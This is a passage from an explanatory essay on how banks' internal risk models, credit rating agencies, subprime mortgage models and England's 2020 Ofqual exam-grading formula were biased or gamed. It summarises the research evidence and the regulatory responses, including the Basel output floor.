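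A bank that uses its own model usually needs less capital for the same loan. If the model estimates a default probability of 0.54%, the risk weight is 76% and the bank needs €6.09 million. At 0.38%, the risk weight is 65% and the bank needs €5.19 million. Lowering the estimate by 0.16 of a percentage point therefore frees €900,000, which can support more lending or go to shareholders.

The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers. At a default probability of 0.06%, the bank needs only €1.9 million.

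### Germany's gradual switch to models

Germany introduced this system in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the Journal of Finance in 2022) studied its effects using the central bank's records of large corporate loans. Only 45 of 1,603 banks, mostly the largest, chose to use models, because the systems were expensive to build.

Those 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once. Supervisors had to approve the model for each portfolio, such as loans to small firms, and the whole process could take five years. While a portfolio waited, the bank still reported default estimates for it, but they did not affect its capital requirement. During the switch, therefore, only some of a bank's estimates could save it money.

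| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated them where it did not. In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

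The two groups of loans went to different companies, which could explain some of the difference in averages. Behn and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks, one with an approved model and one still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the same probability, since a company that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank that used its estimate to set its capital requirement.

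### Incentives or poor models?

Bad modelling could explain large errors, but not why they were larger where banks gained more from them. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under approved models into four equal groups by the bank's estimate of the probability of default. The last two columns show the capital for an unsecured loan of €100, calculated first from the banks' estimates and then from the share of loans that defaulted.

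| Bank's estimate | Actual defaults ÷ estimate | Capital from estimates | Capital from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The underestimate was proportionally largest for the borrowers that looked safest, where banks gain most from it under the formula. Random error would produce some of this pattern, because a group chosen for its low estimates will include many that are too low by chance. But random error would also make estimates in the highest group too high on average, and those estimates were also too low. When the researchers sorted companies by the average of their banks' earliest estimates, which is less affected by chance errors, the difference was in the same direction but much smaller.

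Banks with less capital to spare and banks that earned more of their income from lending also reported lower probabilities than other banks did for the same company in the same year. Among the 45 banks, the larger ones underreported less, which fits the incentive explanation less well because they had more money to spend on finding ways to reduce their capital.

Several other explanations are possible:

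- **The recession.** Models built on good years will underestimate defaults in a bad one. But the same banks' other estimates did not have this bias, and the gap between the two groups of loans lasted through the recovery to 2012.
- **The order of approval.** Supervisors let through the models with the best data first. That should have made the approved models more accurate, and they were in fact slightly better at telling which borrowers would default. Their relative accuracy was better even though their absolute accuracy was worse.
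- **Winning the wrong customers.** If several honest banks compete for a borrower, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win. Its estimates would then be too low for the loans it makes, even if they were right on average for everyone who applied. This probably happened to some extent, but a bank that won business through optimism should have charged less interest, and these banks charged more.
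- **Rigid rules.** Supervisors discouraged banks from overriding an approved model too often, so a bank might have known that an estimate was out of date and left it alone. But under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the formula's inputs, risk weights were lower and losses higher. The researchers had too little data to confirm this difference in their strictest tests.

The interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew the risk. Even for the same company in the same year, loans with lower reported risk carried higher rates. But the researchers had to work out the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only about 4% of observations. Rates also depend on competition and on what else the bank sells the customer.

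Banks underestimated defaults mostly on new loans. By 2010, they had underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on those made in the year before. Loans still under the standard method showed no such difference. Banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered old estimates, since an existing loan's estimate hardly changed when it moved to an approved model.

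Behn and colleagues suggest, without accusing the banks of fraud, that banks may have stopped putting unfavourable *soft information* into their estimates, meaning knowledge that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. An officer who leaves out those doubts hasn't falsified a number, and a supervisor who checks the file will find nothing wrong.

Using actual defaults instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The reform also helped big banks grow, since those that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. Some of that lending may have been useful, and the study does not compare its benefits with the greater risk of bank failures.

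### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's default probability separately. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates of 15 banks on thousands of such loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, while another's were 69% above it.

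The banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its risk estimates were about 0.07 of a percentage point lower. Across whole portfolios, the difference between the estimates of weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point. Lowering an estimate by less than that, from 1.5% to 0.8%, would reduce the risk weight on a typical loan from 90% to 75% and the capital required for it by a sixth.

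Plosser and Santos point out that poor skill should lead to errors in both directions, but these errors were mostly in one direction. The pattern also held within individual banks, whose estimates fell relative to other banks' when their own capital ratios fell. This suggests that the cause wasn't just low-capital banks being more relaxed about risk. The pattern was weaker for companies listed on the stock market, where outsiders have more information to check estimates against.

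The weaker banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the estimates left out more of what the banks knew. A supervisor could correct a constant bias by adding the same amount to every estimate, but that would not recover the missing information.

This comparison doesn't include the true level of risk, so if every bank in the group underestimated it, the median would be too low as well. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period and not yet using the estimates to set their capital, although they expected to.

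Other evidence suggests that much of the disagreement between banks is noise. In an earlier Federal Reserve analysis of nine banks, default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or consistently below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces disagreement partly to differences in models and private information, as well as to incentives. A regulator that treated every low estimate as an attempt to hold less capital would therefore penalize some banks whose estimates were low because they knew their customers better.

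### Trading losses and a weak penalty

Defaults take years to accumulate, but a bank's trading desk makes or loses money every day. Banks report their *value at risk*, which here means a loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors can count the breaches, which are days when the actual loss was larger. If the reported figure is accurate, there should be about 0.63 breaches a quarter on average, however much risk the bank takes.

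*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts the days on which trading losses exceeded banks' own risk estimates at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. These breaches averaged 0.09 a quarter before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards, so banks overstated their trading risk in calm years and understated it when the danger was greatest. The average for the whole period was 0.54, close to the correct rate, because these errors offset each other.

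Sudden market turmoil would cause extra breaches at honest banks too, so the researchers controlled for whatever affected all banks in a given quarter and for lasting differences between banks. A bank whose equity had fallen by one standard deviation still had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average number.

The penalty rules provided a second test. A bank with up to four breaches in a year had to hold capital of three times its reported risk. From the fifth breach on, it faced more scrutiny and a higher multiple, which reached four at ten breaches. Another breach therefore increased the penalty more for a bank just below the threshold than for one just above it. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as those just below. A deteriorating model could also push a bank over the threshold and cause more breaches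 afterwards, but it is hard to see why models should get so much worse between the fourth breach and the fifth.

The penalty does not reliably catch small understatements of risk. If daily results follow a bell curve, an honest bank should have about 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days, and a bank that understates its risk by 10% should have about 4.5. The second bank would have a slightly better than even chance of staying at four or fewer and avoiding the penalty, while the honest bank would have five or more in about one year in nine.

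Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, studied 17 banks up to 2019 and concluded that the penalties were too weak to deter misreporting. Banks that had underreported more were less likely to switch to a model that required more capital. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, underreporting at American banks rose by 50%. Sizova expects the newer international rules to make the problem worse because they halve the extra capital a bank must hold after too many breaches.

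### Approval, standard weights and the floor

Approving models in advance is the gentlest of the central responses, but the German supervisors had already approved the models that turned out to be biased. They examined one model at a time, and a single portfolio has few defaults. If a bank reports a default rate of 0.4% on 1,000 loans when the true figure is 0.5%, the supervisor will see about five defaults in a year instead of four. Even over ten years, the supervisor would see about 50 instead of 40, and chance could easily produce that difference. Behn and colleagues could see the bias because they pooled many banks' results. They also had data on some interest rates, which supervisors did not see.

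Supervisors have since become stricter. In 2017 the European Central Bank began more than 200 on-site investigations of banks' models, and the international rules agreed that year set minimum values for some of the banks' estimates.

Standard weights remove the bank's estimate, but they treat different loans as equally risky. Under a flat weight of 100%, loans to a sound company and a struggling one require the same capital, and the struggling one pays more interest. Finer categories reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos (2018), in *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives*, found that when capital requirements depend on credit ratings, banks with less capital choose loans that are riskier in a downturn and pay higher interest than others with the same rating.

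The Basel Committee's 72.5% output floor combines the two methods. A bank might have €10 billion of unsecured loans to very safe companies, for which the standard weight is 100% and the bank's models correctly give 50%.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | €10 billion | €800 million |
| Bank's models | €5 billion | €400 million |
| Models with the floor | €7.25 billion | €580 million |

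The floor makes this honest bank hold €180 million more capital than its risk justifies. It also gives the bank a reason to switch to riskier loans, which pay more interest. If the bank replaces a safe loan with one whose correct weight is 90%, the standard total stays the same and so does the floor. The bank could replace about €5.6 billion of its safe loans this way, more than half of them, before its capital requirement rose.

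A bank at the floor gains nothing from lowering its estimates further, but a bank above the floor does gain. If the correct models for another €10 billion of loans gave an average risk weight of 90%, lowering the estimates to the floor would reduce required capital by €140 million. Regulators could instead mark up every bank's estimates by a fixed percentage, but banks that expected the mark-up would have a reason to submit lower estimates.

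The floor's cost to safe lenders depends on how many of the loans rated safe really are. In the German data, banks estimated that their lowest-risk loans needed €1.90 of capital per €100, but based on actual defaults they needed €6.10. A floor at 72.5% of the standard €8 would have required €5.80. For a bank that held only such loans, the floor would have been much closer to the capital needed than the bank's own estimate was. These loans were all to companies, though, and the period included a severe recession, so the result may not hold for mortgages.

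The EU, the UK and the US have taken different routes:

- **EU.** The floor took effect in 2025 at 50% of the standard total. It is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, banks may use a weight of 65% instead of 100% in the floor calculation for companies that have no credit rating and an estimated default probability of at most 0.5%. This answers the complaint about safe loans, but it makes part of the floor depend on the estimates it is supposed to limit.
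- **UK.** The floor is due to start on 1 January 2027 at 60% and reach 72.5% in 2030.
- **US.** The largest banks currently calculate their requirement with both models and standard weights and must use whichever is more demanding, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital recalibration* explains. This works roughly like a floor of 100%. Under the March 2026 proposal, they would stop using models for credit risk, so a floor there would have nothing to limit.

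The American proposal would keep models for trading risk, with a standard method as a "credible fallback" (OCC, *Bulletin 2026-9*, 2026). Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the proposal rejects the output floor for that risk. The US would therefore be stricter than the Basel standard about loans and looser about trading, even though the evidence of underreporting covers both. Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the month.

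### Who pays for a credit rating

Rating agencies once sold books of ratings to investors. Photocopiers made those books easy to share, and the agencies began to charge the companies and governments that issue bonds instead. An issuer wants a high rating because investors then accept a lower interest rate. On a €500 million bond, a rating that cuts the rate by 0.2 percentage points saves the issuer €1 million a year.

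Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, but S&P did not charge corporate bond issuers until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses those four years as a natural experiment. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so that a change in the economy or in the quality of new bonds would affect both. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying S&P. When S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

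S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, on bonds from issuers that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit. A general change in its standards would explain this pattern less easily. The study shows that who paid S&P affected its ratings, but it does not show which ratings were more accurate. S&P might have been too strict when investors paid, since investors lose more from a default than from missing a good bond.

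Competition may not discipline rating agencies, because issuers can take their business to the most generous one. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch as a competitor to Moody's and S&P. Fitch gained more market share in some industries than in others, and where its share rose, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default.

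That result is less secure than the one about S&P's switch, because Fitch didn't gain customers at random. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argued that Fitch had a larger market share in industries that also differed in other ways. Once they allowed for those differences, they found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings.

### Adjustments above the agency's own model

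The largest failures came in *collateralised debt obligations*, or CDOs. To create one, a bank pools many loans or bonds and sells slices of the pool. Investors in the top slice are paid first, so that slice can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if the loans are mediocre. The larger the AAA slice, the more the bank can raise cheaply from the same pool.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA slice that a leading agency allowed in 916 CDOs with the slice its main model implied. The agency frequently allowed more. If the model implied an AAA slice of 70% in a €1 billion pool and the agency approved 80%, another €100 million of the pool would be rated AAA.

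The usual good reasons for analysts to depart from a model explained little of these adjustments. The clearest pattern was that the CDOs with the smallest AAA slices under the model received the largest increases. CDOs with larger increases later had more severe downgrades. These analysts overruled a formula, as the managers did with the hiring test, but the analysts' employer also earned fees from the customers who benefited.

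The model also applied a looser standard than the agency's own. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. A regulator that required the agency to follow its model exactly would have prevented the upward adjustments but not this lower standard.

### Why reputation works better for some ratings

Agencies argue that inflating ratings would ruin them, because issuers pay only for ratings that investors trust. This argument is quite persuasive for ordinary corporate bonds. An agency rates thousands of companies, so no single fee is worth much compared with its reputation, and investors can regularly check its ratings against defaults. Covitz and Harrison (2003), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*, looked for signs that agencies delayed downgrades to please important customers.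 They found little evidence of this and concluded that concern for reputation was the stronger influence.

Corporate ratings also rank borrowers sensibly. In S&P's records since 1981, almost no AAA companies default within a year, compared with under 0.2% of those rated BBB, about 3% of those rated B and more than a quarter of those rated CCC or lower. An agency can inflate its grades somewhat without changing this order, so investors can still learn a lot from ratings about which of two companies is safer.

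Reputation was a weaker restraint on CDO ratings. A few large banks brought the agencies much of that business, so losing one was expensive. The products were also new, and years could pass before losses revealed that a rating had been too high. Feedback on the German default estimates was also slow, whereas a bank's trading risk figures are tested every day. Yet banks short of capital understated trading risk too, so quick feedback is not enough if the penalty is small.

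These studies do not show how ratings would change if rating agencies were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, the remedy that worked for Gujarat's pollution auditors. Having investors pay for ratings again would leave some conflicts. An investor who already owns a bond does not want a downgrade, and a bank or insurer whose capital requirement depends on ratings may prefer generous ones.

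### When lenders respond to the formula

A central formula can also go wrong, even though it has no customers and earns no fees, because the people it assesses can change what they do. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records, issued from 1997 to 2006. Over those years, lenders increasingly sold the loans to investors instead of keeping them.

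Investors judged a loan by a short list of reported facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Lenders that planned to keep a loan also cared about facts not on the list, such as whether the borrower's job was secure, but lenders that planned to sell it had little reason to check, because what they learned would not raise the price.

The effect on a formula can be large even if every reported fact is true. Suppose that 80% of applicants with a certain credit score have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, while the other 20% have insecure jobs and a 25% chance. A careful lender turns most of the second group away, so they make up only 5% of its borrowers, and 6% of its loans default. A formula estimated from those loans will predict 6% for anyone with that score. If lenders then stop checking jobs and accept everyone with that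 score, 9% will default, even though the applicants and their scores are the same as before.

Rajan and colleagues found signs of such a change. Over time, lenders relied increasingly on the reported facts alone to set interest rates, and the rates became worse at predicting default. A statistical model estimated from the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, predicted too few defaults in the later years. Its errors were largest for borrowers whose unreported facts mattered most, such as those who had not fully documented their income. Falling house prices also caused many defaults towards the end of the period, so lenders' behaviour probably did not cause the whole error.

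Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve the problem of banks' models by supplying their own, because a bank that can't alter the model can still look for borrowers whom it rates as safer than they are. The bank will usually find them before the supervisor does, because it meets the borrowers and the supervisor sees only the data.

Re-estimating a formula frequently would help, but mortgage defaults arrive months or years after the loan, and by then the lender may have made thousands more. A regulator could get an earlier warning from the interest rates lenders charge. If two groups of loans have the same predicted risk but one group has a much higher rate, the regulator should find out why before the defaults arrive. This works best while lenders keep the loans, because a lender that sells them may no longer know why the rates differ.

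## A central correction applied nationwide: England's 2020 exam grades

Mortgage lenders had years to learn which facts the formulas used. Ofqual applied its exam formula to English schools only once, in the summer of 2020, and published the details after schools had submitted their grades. Schools had little chance to game the formula, so the problems came mostly from the correction itself.

### Why the ranks counted more than the grades

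In June 2020, schools sent the exam boards more than 5 million grades, including 718,276 for A levels, along with a ranking of the students within each grade. Two teachers had to sign off each judgement, and the head had to declare that the grades and ranks followed Ofqual's guidance. Because schools were closed, Ofqual could not train teachers to apply a common standard.

For each subject, the exam boards combined a school's rankings within each grade into one list, with the A* students at the top. After that, the teachers' grades affected results only in small classes. Ofqual preferred the rankings because teachers rank students more accurately than they grade them. In a public consultation, 54% of responses supported putting more weight on the statistics.

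Ofqual could instead have predicted each student's grade from their GCSEs, but this would have overruled teachers' rankings of their students on weak evidence. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.57 to 0.71 between GCSE and A-level results, so GCSEs account for only about a third to a half of the variation in A-level results.

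### How the model worked

After testing 11 versions, Ofqual chose the Direct Centre Performance model (exam boards call a school or college a "centre"). Its *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020) made every exam board use the same calculation.

The model starts with the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* gives the example of a school where 42.7% of past students got a B or better.

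**Adjustment for GCSEs.** This year's students may be stronger or weaker than earlier ones. Ofqual sorted students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE result and calculated how often each band reached each A-level grade. In the example subject, 94.5% of students in the top band got a B or better, compared with 26.3% in the fifth. At these national rates, 38.3% of the example school's past students and 43.7% of its 2020 students would get a B or better, so the new students look somewhat stronger. The formula adds that difference to the school's past results:

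P_kj = (1 − r_j) × c_kj + r_j × (c_kj + q_kj − p_kj)

This simplifies to P_kj = c_kj + r_j × (q_kj − p_kj), where:

- *j* is the school and *k* is the grade.
- *P_kj* is the predicted share of the school's 2020 students who get grade *k* or better.
- *c_kj* is the share of its past students who got grade *k* or better.
- *p_kj* is the share of its past students who would have done so at the national rates.
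- *q_kj* is the same figure for its 2020 students.
- *r_j* is the share of students with usable GCSE records, among either the past or the 2020 students, whichever is smaller.

The example school has GCSE records for 89% of its 2020 students, so the prediction is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. The school had been doing better than the national rates implied, and it keeps that advantage because the formula adds only the change in its students' expected results. If a school had no GCSE records, its prediction would equal its past results.

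The example school has 35 students, and 47.5% of 35 is 16.6, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking get at least a B. The exam board fills every other grade the same way.

The schools' results might still add up to too many or too few of some grades nationally. The exam boards therefore gave each student an artificial mark, on a scale with 100 marks per grade, based on the student's rank and the school's predicted shares. They then set national grade boundaries so that results for students with GCSE records matched the national prediction. Students who had only just reached a grade through rounding had marks close to the boundary, so they were the first to lose that grade if the boundary rose.

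The model did not extrapolate trends in schools' results. Ofqual had found that only 0.8% of schools improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016, so a rising trend was rarely a good guide to the next year. But a department that had just replaced a poor teacher with an excellent one would get grades based on the poor teacher's results.

### The last student in a class of 20

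Suppose the model predicts 3 A*s, 4 As, 6 Bs, 4 Cs, 2 Ds and 1 E for a class of 20. Their teacher has given 6 A*s, 6 As, 5 Bs and 3 Cs. Leaving out the national alignment, the students get these grades:

| Rank in class | Teacher's grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A* | A* |
| 4–6 | A* | A |
| 7 | A | A |
| 8–12 | A | B |
| 13 | B | B |
| 14–17 | B | C |
| 18–19 | C | D |
| 20 | C | E |

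The student ranked last falls from a C to an E because, after the adjustment for GCSEs, about one in 20 of the school's earlier students got an E. Her teacher may have been right that she would get a C, but the model cannot test this, because the only facts it uses about her are her rank and her GCSE results, which are a small part of the class's average. The model would have produced the same grades, from A* to E, if the teacher had expected all 20 students to get a C.

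Real exam results also vary more than the model allows. If each of the 20 students had a 5% chance of an E, independently of the others, the class would get no E in about 36% of years, but the model gives one every year. Over many classes this produces the right number of Es, but in more than a third of them a student gets an E when nobody would have got one in the exam.

Rounding could even create a fail. If 3% of students at a school had failed in the past, the expected number in a class of 20 would be 0.6, which rounds to one. The lowest-ranked student would then fail unless the national alignment raised their grade.

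### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide when a school has had only a few students in a subject. Ofqual therefore made an exception based on the harmonic mean of two numbers, this year's students (*a*) and all the past students in the data (*b*):

H = 2ab / (a + b)

If H was below 5, the teachers' grades stood, and if it was above 15, only the model counted. In between, the exam board mixed the two sets of grade shares, giving the teachers' less weight as H rose. For a class of 6 with 18 past students, H is 9, so the teachers' grades had 60% of the weight. A school with the same number of students every year kept its teachers' grades in classes of up to three, and only the model counted in classes of ten or more.

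Teachers' grades were generous on average, so this exception helped students in small classes, as Ofqual knew it would. In Ofqual's simulation, which raised 30% of students by one grade to imitate generous teachers, the exception increased the national share of A grades or better by 0.9 percentage points. Higher thresholds of 10 and 20 would have increased it by 1.5 points. Ofqual could have offset the increase by marking larger classes more harshly, but decided that students in those classes should not get lower grades because of the exception.

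The benefit depended heavily on the subject. In German, only 2% of schools had enough students for the model alone to determine the grades, compared with 71% in mathematics. Among students with GCSE records, the share with an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above the national prediction in German, compared with 0.4 in mathematics.

The change in grades also varied by type of school. Independent schools often have small A-level classes, while sixth-form and further education colleges tend to have large ones. The share of A grades or better rose from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6% at independent schools and from 19.8% to 21.8% at comprehensives, but only from 20.5% to 20.8% at the colleges. Independent schools and comprehensives both increased their share by about a tenth, so the colleges have the strongest grounds for complaint. These figures don't separate class size from other differences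 between the schools, but the results by subject suggest that class size mattered a lot.

### The effect on national results

The model removed most of the increase that the teachers' grades would have caused.

| Share of A-level entries | Exams, 2019 | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or better | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |

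To achieve this, it lowered 39.1% of A-level grades (about 281,000), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more.

Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of the calculated grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. That figure includes grades the model lowered by one, and one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. In the class of 20, 95% of the calculated grades are also within one grade of the teacher's, even though the model lowered 15 of them.

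### A test with the right ranks

Ofqual tested the model by predicting the 2019 results from those of earlier years. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade of the actual result. These figures exclude schools with fewer than ten students in the subject, most of which would have had some form of exception in 2020.

Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019, so for the test it ranked students by their actual exam marks. The test therefore checked whether the model could predict how many of each grade a school would get, but assumed that teachers would rank every student correctly. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures depended on this assumption.

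A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much error the assumption could hide. Suppose the model predicts the number of each grade perfectly, with the same proportions as in the class of 20. If teachers rank the students correctly, every student gets the right grade. Now suppose the teachers' ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by exam marks, which is within the range earlier studies found for predicted and achieved grades. If ability follows a bell curve, only about 44% of students get the right grade, and about 89% are within one grade. The real figures for 2020 would also have included the model's errors in predicting each school's results.

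Teachers' estimates can be about as accurate as the model on the measure Ofqual used. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* reproduces a study of 60,824 A-level results from before the A* grade was introduced. Teachers predicted 49% of them exactly and 91% to within one grade. Having one fewer grade made this easier, but the teachers also had to rank the students themselves. The 2019 test is good evidence that the model could remove the national bias in teachers' grades, but it does not show that the model was more accurate than teachers for individual students.

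Ofqual also compared the model's accuracy with that of exam marking. The model was about as likely to predict a student's grade exactly as an ordinary marker's marks were to lead to the same grade as the senior examiner's. This comparison has the same weakness, because it relies on the true ranks. Students who doubt an exam mark can also ask someone to check their script, but students in 2020 had no scripts to check.

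### Strong students at average schools

Before results day, journalists and schools worried most about very able students at schools with average results. The formula shows why. Suppose nobody at a school has earned an A* in a subject for three years, and all its students in those years were in the fifth GCSE band of Ofqual's example. This year's class has 19 similar students and one from the top band.

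Nationally, 36.1% of top-band students get an A* in the example subject, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth band. The new student therefore raises the school's predicted share of A*s from zero to about 1.8%. In a class of 20, that is 0.36 of a student, which rounds down to zero. Judging by her GCSEs alone, she has more than a one in three chance of an A*, and her teacher may be almost certain she would get one, but she will get an A unless the national alignment moves her up.

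Ofqual tried to find such students in advance. It looked for those at or near the top of their school's list whose calculated grade differed from their teacher's, and who had either unusually good GCSEs or an unusually high grade from their teacher. The search based on GCSEs flagged 0.4% of entries, and the one based on teachers' grades flagged 0.3%.

Neither number is a count of mistakes, because a student with excellent GCSEs whose teacher predicts an A* may be exceptional, or may be heading for an A and have a generous teacher. The ranks, GCSEs and past results can be identical in the two cases. A school's claim that a student is exceptional is more believable if the school was strict with its other students, but Ofqual still did not think the evidence was strong enough to change grades. The search also covered only outstanding students, so it would have missed the student who fell from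 a C to an E.

Ofqual concluded that appeals were necessary to identify unreliable grades. Students could not appeal on their own. Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) explains that the school appealed for them, on limited grounds such as the use of the wrong data. Appeals would also have taken time, and students needed their grades within weeks to take up university places. If only one in ten of the lowered A-level grades had led to an appeal, there would have been about 28,000 cases.

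### The withdrawal

Students received their calculated A-level grades on 13 August 2020. The public reaction was so strong that Ofqual dropped the correction before GCSE results came out a week later. It told the exam boards to award the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, and later apologised for the distress. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) confirms that nobody used the planned appeals process.

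Under the new rule, no student lost a grade because of earlier students' results. But picking the higher of two estimates adds to the bias, because it keeps either source's errors in the student's favour. In practice students almost always received the teacher's grade, since the calculated grade was higher for only about one A-level entry in 50.

The rule also brought back the differences between schools. If one school graded its students accurately and another raised every student's grade by one, similar students received different results. The formula did not make up the difference for most students at the strict school.

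### Fair to schools or fair to students?

Ofqual's main defence of the correction was that, without it, students whose schools graded strictly would lose out to those whose schools graded generously, and inflated grades would be unfair to students who had taken exams in 2019 or would take them in 2021. The government had also told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years.

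The Royal Statistical Society (2020) accepted that teachers' grades would probably be too high and that correcting them was reasonable. But in a letter sent the day after the results, it complained that Ofqual had treated the ranks as free of error and schools' results as almost fixed. It wanted the correction to give more weight to individual students' performance and to allow for uncertainty, even if national results then rose somewhat more.

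Ranks are least certain in the middle of a class, where many students are about equally good. In the class of 20, the students ranked 7 and 8 may be impossible to tell apart, but one gets an A and the other a B. Ofqual recognised this problem for colleges with more than 500 students taking GCSE English or mathematics, and let them rank most of their students in groups of ten. Everyone in a group received the highest grade that the model gave to any of its members. Doing the same in ordinary classes would have raised grades, and a group of ten would have been half of a class of 20.

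Giving more weight to the teachers' grades would not have solved the problem either, because it changes how many of each grade a class gets without adding evidence about the student at the bottom. Ofqual considered a version of the model that included the teachers' grades for every class, with a weight of 6/(H + 6). For a class of 20 with 60 past students, H is 30, so the weight would have been a sixth. In the example, this raises the predicted share of students with a D or better from 95% to 95.8%, which still leaves one student with an E.

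Some schools had better evidence, in mock exams and coursework, but it was uneven. Many students had not finished their coursework, and exam boards had not checked the marking. Collecting and comparing such work from thousands of schools in a few months would have been a huge job. The society's criticism of the ranks is right, but there was no quick way to replace them in the summer of 2020.

The society's second complaint was about secrecy, over which Ofqual had more choice. The society had offered two of its Fellows as expert advisers, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society believed would have stopped them commenting on the final model for some years. The society objected and says it never got an official reply. It also argued that people should be able to judge whether a procedure is fair before they know who will gain or lose from it. Publishing the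 class of 20 in June would have let teachers, parents and statisticians debate the procedure's fairness two months earlier.

*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the episode, found that the staff involved had acted with honesty and integrity, and that the task was always going to be extremely difficult. But it also found that the exam regulators had not fully explained the limits of their models. They had checked results mostly for large groups, with little human review of individual grades, and relied on appeals to catch mistakes. The review said it was predictable that large gaps between teachers' grades and calculated grades would concern the public. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and had to abandon them too, so the details of Ofqual's formula cannot fully explain why it failed.

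According to the review, a major cause of the anger was a belief that the models had harmed poorer students. The averages give little support to this belief. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides students into thirds by how deprived their home area is. The table shows how far the least deprived third was ahead of the most deprived third.

| Gap in percentage points | Exams, 2019 | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
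|---|---|---|---|
| A or better | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| C or better | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

The calculated grades slightly narrowed both gaps compared with 2019. Compared with the teachers' grades, they narrowed the gap at the top but widened it at grade C, where the model lowered poorer students' results more. Ofqual warns against reading much into these differences, partly because teachers usually overpredict more for disadvantaged students. But the gap between groups can stay stable even if the model makes serious mistakes within them. If it wrongly lowers one poor student's grade and wrongly raises another's, the group's average can stay the same.

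### What the teachers' grades looked like afterwards

The withdrawal left researchers with the largest collection of teachers' grades in the UK. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared them with exam results from 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, at both GCSE and A level. Otherwise the patterns had changed little, and prior attainment was still by far the best predictor of a student's grade.

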